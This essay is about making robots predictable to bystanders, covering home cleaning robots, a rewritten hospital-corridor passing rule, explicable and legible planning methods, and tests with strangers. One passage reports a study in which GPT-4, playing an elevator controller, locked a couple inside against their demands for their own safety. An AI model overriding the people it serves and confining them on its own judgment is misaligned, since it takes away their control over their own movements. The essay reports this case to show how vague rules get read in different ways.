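A cleaner who has watched the robot only under software control will expect it to wait for her at the doorway, and she will be right 90% of the time until an operator takes over. After that she will be wrong more often than right, and she will probably still step into the doorway with confidence. If she can tell who is in control and has seen how the operators behave, she can expect the robot not to wait and will be right 70% of the time. From the light alone, she would learn only that her old expectation might no longer hold. Operators also differ from one another, so what she learns from one may not apply to the next.

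Human control might make a robot easier to predict in other respects. An operator can recognize that two people are arguing in the kitchen and keep the robot out. People also know a lot about how other people behave, so a guest could wave the robot past and expect a sensible response, but only if she knew that an operator was watching through the cameras.

Home-cleaning robots in San Francisco differ in who controls them. Since July 2026, Tau Robotics has offered humanoid cleaners for $30 an hour in a pilot open to 1,000 households. CBS News' *Are humanoid robots ready to scrub your kitchen* (2026) describes them as wearing black company uniforms, which don't show who is in control. Tau's chief executive told KTVU that a human operator and AI jointly control each robot (*Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city*). With shared control, there may be no clear moment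 of takeover for a light to mark. A competitor, Gatsby, says its robots clean with no live operator, according to PYMNTS's *$30 an Hour Buys a Robot Housekeeper in San Francisco*.

Tau limits its cleaning sessions to an hour, so residents have little time to learn a robot's habits. They booked the robot, but otherwise they are nearly as new to it as their guests.

### Who benefits from familiarity

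The argument that robots are easier to read in homes rests on repetition. A home has a fixed layout, and the robot does a limited number of chores in it, often at regular times. Most people learned the Texas robot's turn signal from one demonstration, and people learned a good deal about a simple script on a grid from watching twenty steps. A resident has thousands of chances to watch, and the tests by Jiang and colleagues suggest that she may even come to recognize patterns in the behavior of a learned policy.

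Repeated observation helps only to a point, though. Dragan's participants improved only a little after watching a robot arm move unnaturally. Visitors who watched R5, the robot with six ranked drives, could not see the timer that sent it to sleep. A household rule that depends on the price of electricity or the owner's calendar would be just as hard to discover, even after a year.

Homes may be harder because the behavior that bystanders have learned to expect from a robot can change. An owner can reschedule a chore from a phone, and a cleaner who visits that day will be relying on last week's schedule. Software can also change a robot's behavior. 1X promises that NEO will learn and gain new capabilities with use, which would make earlier observations less reliable. In a smart home, a resident may set off a change without meaning to. Trace2TAP, which its developers tested in offices, derives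 rules from records of how people use their devices and proposes changes to those rules when people manually reverse an automated action. Someone still has to choose among the proposals, but others in the room may never hear about the change.

Expectancy violation theory predicts that people with firm expectations will notice such changes most, so the residents and workers who know the robot best, and who are most likely to have stopped watching it, may be the most surprised.

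The evidence suggests that how well the findings carry over depends on a person's role in the home. The person who sets a home robot's rules can probably predict it better than any pedestrian can predict a delivery robot, although people's mistakes with faulty rules show that even the person who wrote a rule can be wrong about what the robot will do. Other residents and regular workers can probably learn behavior that repeats and depends on things they can see, as long as the rules and the controller stay the same. A first-time guest may find a home robot harder to predict than a robot on the street. She already knows the convention a robot follows when it waits for a green light, but she can't know when her host wants the table cleared unless the host tells her.

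This evidence is weakest on what happens over time. The experiments on smart-home rules gave people written rules and hypothetical situations, and the studies of shared homes mostly concern cameras, speakers and thermostats, which don't move around the home. Researchers still need to follow households with a robot for several months and ask the person who configures it, the other residents, the cleaner and any guests to predict what it will do next. They would need a log of every change to the rules, the software and the controller. They could then compare predictions from the week before each change with those from the week after, and see how long everyone else takes to predict the robot's behavior as well as the person who made the change.

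## Writing specifications for the people nearby

An engineer writing a robot's specification today can't wait for a study that follows households for months, so she has to use the existing evidence and fill the gaps with inference. Her specification also has to work for bystanders who will read at most a sentence on a sign.

Suppose a specification for a delivery robot in a hospital corridor starts with the rule "Keep a safe distance from people." The corridor is 2.4 meters wide, the robot is 60 centimeters wide, and a visitor is walking toward it down the middle. Even if the robot drives right against the wall, the gap between them will be about 35 centimeters. If "safe" means at least a meter, the robot can't drive past her. It could stop, but she would still come closer than a meter as she walked by, so a stricter reading requires it to back away. If the safe distance depends on speed,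 the robot may pass her slowly. An engineer could defend any of these three behaviors, and the visitor can't tell which one to expect. The rule also doesn't specify when the robot reacts, which side it takes, or whether it may change course halfway.

### When a model has to interpret the rule

An engineer who turns the rule into fixed code has to choose one reading. If she gives it to an AI model in words, the model interprets it anew in each situation, and models often interpret it differently. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge whether chatbot responses complied with 56 rules adapted from an Anthropic constitution. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. One of the five most disputed rules called for "caution and conservative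 judgment", which is about as vague as "a safe distance".

In one dialogue, GPT-4 played an elevator controller bound by Asimov's Three Laws. After a passenger mentioned a lockdown because of a deadly virus, a couple got in and insisted on going to the lobby. The model locked them in to keep them safe, then later released them, reasoning that holding them any longer would do more harm than good. Even if the couple had known all three laws, they might not have predicted that the elevator would lock them in.

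He and colleagues measure disagreement as entropy:

H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of judges who give a particular answer, and Σ sums over all the answers. Five judges who agree score 0. With natural logarithms, a three-to-two split scores 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two possible answers. The researchers tried two ways to lower this score, and both made judgments significantly more consistent. One was to tell the models how to interpret a rule, for instance narrowly by its wording or broadly by its purpose. The other was to have a model rewrite the rule until judges with different approaches agreed more often. Rewriting is more useful to bystanders, who might see the new rule but would never see the instructions for interpreting it.

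*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's Model Spec with requests that set two values against each other. Three AI models judged whether 5,000 responses complied with the Spec, and each pair agreed on only 68% to 77% of them. The requests were deliberately hard, so these figures are weak evidence about routine cases. The study also found that comparing different models' responses is an easy way to locate faulty rules. When five OpenAI models responded to a request very differently, all five failed the compliance check in 9.7% of cases, compared with 0.7% when they responded alike. In other cases, very different responses all passed, just as a robot that stops, backs away or creeps past someone might in each case be keeping a safe distance.

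An engineer can check whether a specification is open to different readings before she builds anything. *Ambiguity Detection and Elimination in Automated Executable Process Modeling* (2026) describes a method that generates several executable versions of one written description, runs them on the same data and treats widely scattered results as a sign of ambiguity. She could similarly have a model write twenty controllers from "Keep a safe distance from people" and run them all in the same simulated encounter.

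Agreement wouldn't prove that the sentence is clear, though. In a case from *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), a model translated one programming task into two formal languages. The translations within each language mostly agreed, but the two languages led to different interpretations of how to treat an empty word.

Adding exceptions is a less reliable repair. Sermanet and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that automatic amendments improved several generated robot constitutions, but ten rounds of amendments lowered the average score of Asimov's Three Laws from 75.1% to 67.7%.

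### The corridor rule, rewritten

The engineer could replace the rule with two sentences on a sign: "This robot moves to its right when you come toward it. If it can't, it stops until you have passed." Her own version needs numbers. These assume that the robot drives at 0.5 meters per second, that visitors walk at 1.1, and that people in this hospital usually keep right:

1. **Trigger.** The rule applies when a person walking toward the robot is 8 meters away or less.
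2. **Signal.** A light on the robot's right side starts blinking. The robot begins to move right within one second, and the light blinks until it reaches the wall. It never blinks at any other time.
3. **Commitment.** The robot is 10 centimeters from the wall before the person is within 3 meters, and it stays there until she is behind it.
4. **Fallback.** If something blocks the wall, or if the person would pass less than half a meter from the robot, it stops and turns on a steady white light at the front. It doesn't move again until she is behind it.

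The robot and the visitor approach each other at 1.6 meters per second, and they are 6.4 meters apart, or four seconds from meeting, when the robot starts to move toward the wall. Moving at an angle of 45 degrees from the middle of the corridor, it reaches the wall in a little over two seconds. By then the visitor is about 3 meters away and has nearly two seconds to react. If she stays in the middle, the gap will be 25 centimeters and the robot will stop, but it can keep going if she moves 25 centimeters to her right.

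Some parts of the rule have better support than others:

| Part of the rule | Support |
|---|---|
| A trigger people can see | Inference. People missed R5's hidden timer but learned scripts that depended on visible blocks. The two studies also differed in many other ways. |
| Few modes that look different | Inference, with some support from simulations |
| Early commitment to a side | Experiments in one corridor with a slow robot. The 8 and 3 meters are estimates. |
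| A light before each move to the side | Small experiments, in which the light helped mainly after a demonstration |
| Stopping and staying stopped | Inference from video recordings of robots that started again too soon |

The trigger is a person walking toward the robot, which both the person and the robot can observe. Each missed detection therefore violates the specification, and the engineer has to find out how often this happens. If the trigger were instead "the detector is at least 70% confident that it sees a person", which is what the software computes, the robot would comply with its specification whenever it overlooked somebody.

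The software may have dozens of internal modes, but the visitor only has to recognize when the robot is driving, moving right or waiting. If the robot stops when it loses its connection, it should look different from when it is waiting for her to pass. Otherwise, she would expect it to move once she is behind it. A text display could read "Waiting for help" when the connection is lost.

Under this commitment, the robot may stop at any moment to avoid a collision, but after stopping it must not start again or change sides while the person is still in front of it. The airport robot that set off into the path of a mother and child would have broken this rule. In the Michigan corridor, Goyal and colleagues found that robots resolved conflicts sooner when they showed a passing side early, even if they chose the side at random.

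The light is useful only if it always means the same thing, so the engineer needs two formulas for it:

G[0,∞) (right light starts blinking → F[0,1] (robot moves right))

G[0,∞) (robot moves right → right light is blinking)

A light without a movement violates the first formula, and a movement without a light violates the second.

### Choosing the plan people expect

A rule like this covers one kind of encounter. For longer tasks, engineers can build people's expectations into the planner. In explicable planning, which Subbarao Kambhampati and his colleagues developed, the planner uses two models. One contains the robot's real abilities and costs, and the other contains what the observer believes about them. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, look for the plan that minimizes this sum:

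cost(plan) + distance(plan, expected plan)

The expected plans are the optimal ones in the observer's model. If there are several, the planner measures the distance from the robot's plan to the nearest one, as the textbook *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) explains.

Kulkarni and colleagues combine three distances. The action distance compares which actions the two plans contain, the causal link distance compares which actions make later ones possible, and the state distance compares the situation after each step. Suppose the visitor expects the corridor robot to turn on its light and then move right, but it moves first and then turns on the light. The plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0. After the first step, she expects a lit robot in the middle of the corridor but sees an unlit one on the right. These situations have nothing in common, so their distance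 is 1. After the second step, the expected and actual situations are identical, so their distance is 0. The state distance is the average of these two values, 0.5, so it reflects the difference in order, which the action distance does not.

People care about the order of a robot's actions. All 20 licensed drivers the researchers asked about self-driving cars wanted the turn signal to come on before a lane change. The drivers also watched simulated plans and marked each action as explicable or not. The researchers used 159 of these assessments to train a model that predicts a plan's explicability score from the three distances.

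The researchers then gave the planner 13 new driving problems. Ten people rated its explicable plan above the most efficient plan for all 13, though the explicable plan was less efficient in seven. In a second test, a robot with a tray delivered drinks and electronic devices. The most efficient plan was to carry a cup and a device together, but the explicable plan was to carry them separately, in case the drink spilled. Nine people preferred the explicable plans, all of which were less efficient.

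These participants knew the goal and judged each action after seeing it, so the tests show that the plans made sense to them but not that they could have predicted the actions. The method also needs a fairly accurate model of what the observer expects. Kulkarni and colleagues built theirs from the drivers' majority answers and, for the delivery robot, from an expert's judgment. Such a model is easier to build for a household chore that most people do the same way than for a robot whose task passersby don't know.

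### Making goals and modes easy to tell apart

When observers don't know a robot's goal, its planner can choose actions that rule out other goals. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) describes a way to do this without building a special planner. The method extends legibility from movement to sequences of actions such as fetching, loading and delivering. Persiani and Hellström first presented it at a workshop in 2021 and posted the paper online in October 2026.

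An existing planner first generates up to 200 different plans for the robot's goal. The software then translates each plan into what the observer would see, which may be less than the robot knows. After each step, it calculates how rational the actions so far would be for each possible goal:

R = cost of the cheapest plan / cost of the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions

Suppose the hospital robot could be going to the kitchen or the laundry. Its first actions fit the shortest route to the kitchen, so R is 1 for the kitchen. They would make the trip to the laundry twice as long as necessary, so R is 0.5 for the laundry. The software converts these values to probabilities in proportion to exp(R/τ), where a lower τ means the observer draws firmer conclusions. With τ = 0.25, the kitchen has a probability of about 0.88. The software averages the legibility over all the steps and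 subtracts a penalty for long plans. The engineer can choose to give early steps more weight in the average.

The penalty turned out to be necessary when Persiani and Hellström tried the method on nine standard kinds of planning problem. Without a penalty, the most legible plans in two of them were three to six times as long as the most efficient ones, partly because the robot could repeat actions to make its goal clearer. In one of the two, a logistics problem, a small penalty reduced the extra length from 221% to 17% and still left the plan 43% more legible by the researchers' measure. The legibility scores all come from a simulated observer, not from people.

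The same two researchers also made the idea work for learned policies. Persiani and Hellström (2022), in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior*, call a policy legible if an observer can tell it apart from the other policies the robot might be following. This is a formal version of the advice to use few modes that look different. The method leaves the trained policy alone and adjusts the value of each action when the robot chooses among them:

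adjusted value = value + α log P(policy | action, situation)

P is the probability that the observer would infer the right policy from the action, and α sets how much P counts. Suppose the corridor robot intends to pass the visitor. Driving straight on has a value of 10, but it would look the same if the robot were about to stop and wait, so P is 0.5. Steering right has a value of 9.5, but P is 0.9. With α = 1, the adjusted values are 9.31 and 9.39, so the robot steers right.

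In a simulated game, an agent drove through tunnels and earned points on cells of its own color. With four possible colors, the modeled observer gave the right policy an average probability of 0.30 at α = 0 and 0.48 at α = 1, while the agent's success rate fell from 99% to 95%. Raising α to 5 increased the probability only to 0.51 but cut the success rate to 87%. An engineer who uses this method should therefore start with a small α. The engineer should also test the result on people, because the modeled observer used the agent's own network.

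### Changing the corridor instead of the robot

Changing the building is sometimes easier than changing the robot's path. In a lobby 10 meters deep, two doors stand 2 meters apart in the far wall, and a robot starts midway between them and drives straight toward the left one. After 3 meters, the observer model from the lobby example, with path length as the cost and an attentive observer, gives the left door a probability of only 0.54. If the robot's two destinations were 8 meters apart, the same straight drive would give 0.90. A hospital could create this separation by moving a drop-off point, without making the robot take a detour.

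Clearing the space may help too. *Through the Clutter* (2024) found that legible robot motion was significantly harder to read in cluttered surroundings. A planner that steered away from objects other than the target did better than the leading existing method in clutter, but only about as well without it.

An engineer might also paint a lane on the floor along the right-hand wall, or give the robot a marked charging bay, so that people know a robot parked there isn't about to move. These suggestions are inferences, because experiments that change a building to make a robot more predictable are hard to find.

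### What minor rules reveal

The robot could also keep right when the corridor is empty. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives a reason why seemingly pointless rules like this can be useful. It distinguishes important rules, which protect somebody's welfare, from "silly rules", such as dress codes, which have no direct effect on it. People seldom see whether others will enforce an important rule, but they see silly rules in use all the time. In a community with many silly rules, it is therefore easier to tell whether people will enforce the important ones.

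The researchers simulated groups of 100 agents in which some members punish violations and others don't. Agents benefit from staying in a group only if more than half of its members are punishers. When 60% were punishers but the agents had become unsure of this, about three quarters of the groups survived a long run if 90% of their interactions involved silly rules. Groups with few silly rules lost most of their members even when they survived. When the real share of punishers fell to 40%, groups with many silly rules broke up faster, which was the right response. Silly rules helped only if they took little effort to enforce, and they were only a burden when agents already knew the share of punishers. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the idea to agents that learn by trial and error.

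Applied to the hospital, this suggests that a robot that always keeps right shows people every day whether it follows its rules. In the simulation, however, the same agents enforce both kinds of rule, so seeing a silly rule enforced is good evidence about the important ones. In a robot, the planner may keep it to the right while a separate safety system makes it stop for people. In that case, a visitor who has seen it keep right a hundred times has learned hardly anything about whether it will stop. A minor rule is informative only if it depends on the same components as the important one. For example, stopping at a painted line whenever someone approaches would visibly test the person detector, but stopping there when nobody is around would not.

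Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also ask what happens when many machines ignore a community's minor rules, but leave the question open. Robots might learn such rules by observation. *Reading the Room* (2026) tests whether language models can learn 48 invented norms only from interactions in a community.

### Asking strangers what happens next

The engineer knows the rule too well to judge whether it is clear, so she needs to test it on people who have never seen the robot. Showing them recordings is a practical way to start. *Legibot* (2024) did this with a simulated restaurant robot that carried orders to tables.

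She films the hospital robot from the eye height of someone walking toward it, from behind, and from a doorway. *A new approach to evaluating legibility* (2022) similarly evaluates a simulated arm from three viewing angles. Each clip ends one second after a light comes on. In half of them the robot goes on to move right, and in the other half it stops and waits, so nobody can do well by always giving the same answer.

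Viewers choose what they think the robot will do in the next three seconds: move to one side or the other, continue straight, stop or back up. Small pictures show the options, because "its right" is confusing for someone facing the robot. Viewers also say how sure they are. Only the first clip each person sees counts toward the main result, since people learn as they watch more clips.

The test needs four groups of 100 people. Two groups see a robot that follows the rewritten rule, one with the sign and one without. The other two see robots that stop, back away or creep past, all of which arguably follow the original rule, and one of these groups first reads a sign with that rule. All the clips end with the robot at the same distance from the person. With groups of this size, the test can reliably detect a rise from 50% to 70% in correct predictions. If the rewritten rule is better only with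 its sign, the behavior isn't clear on its own and the hospital will have to make sure people see the sign.

The engineer should set the pass mark in advance. If she wants to be confident that more than 80% of strangers predict correctly, at least 87 of the 100 people in a group must do so. If the true rate were only 80%, a result that good would occur less than 5% of the time.

A visitor who expects the robot to move when it is going to wait loses a few seconds, but one who expects it to wait when it is going to move may step in front of it. The second mistake is more serious, so it needs its own limit. It can occur only in the 50 or so clips where the robot moves, so even if nobody makes it in those clips, the true rate could be as high as about 6%.

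If many people fail, the engineer should change the robot before she changes the sign. If some take the blinking light as an instruction to walk on that side, as people did in the Texas pilot study, she could remove the light, have the robot start moving earlier and test it again.

Even a good result would not show that the rule works in the corridor. Goyal and colleagues object that tests with passive observers suit robot arms better than hallways, where people watch the robot and adjust to it at the same time. The engineer should next have people walk past the robot while thinking about something else, and measure how early they change course. Whatever the first result, the rule also needs a live test with blind visitors, which it would probably fail because it doesn't yet include sound.

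### Longer trips, pranks and people in doorways

The detour to the wall and back adds about 66 centimeters, or 1.3 seconds, to each encounter, and waiting adds around three seconds. A robot that meets 200 people in a shift and has to wait for half of them loses about nine minutes, which most hospitals could accept. Crowds are a bigger problem because the rule applies once a visitor is within 8 meters, a distance that takes about seven seconds to walk. If another visitor comes within that distance at least every seven seconds, a robot that has stopped will never start again. The hospital could keep the robot out of the corridor during visiting hours or have it call an operator after a minute. If the hospital let the robot push through after a minute, the sign would no longer be true.

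People can also exploit a rule they know. Anyone can hold up this robot for as long as they like by standing by the right-hand wall, and the children who blocked the Pittsburgh robots discovered something similar without a sign. Studies of whether publishing a rule makes this more common are hard to find. One response would be to make the robot harder to read for people who mean harm. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) presents a planner that does this, assigning each observer a motive between 1 (friendly) and −1 (hostile). When a friendly and a hostile observer can see the same part of the path, the planner's compromise makes the motion less legible to the friendly one. Everyone in a corridor sees the same robot, so confusing a thief would also confuse the patients. The hospital would do better to publish what the robot does in the next few seconds and keep its route and cargo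 secret.

Friendly observers can have conflicting needs too. A visitor walking toward the robot will find its move to the wall clear and considerate. But someone opening a door on that side won't have seen the light, and will find the robot passing 10 centimeters from the doorway. The engineer could make the robot stop before every door, but that would slow it down and puzzle the people walking behind it. The engineer could also keep it farther from the wall near doors, but then it would have to stop for visitors more often. Or the hospital could run the robot only in corridors with doors on one side, and have it wait by the wall without doors when somebody comes.
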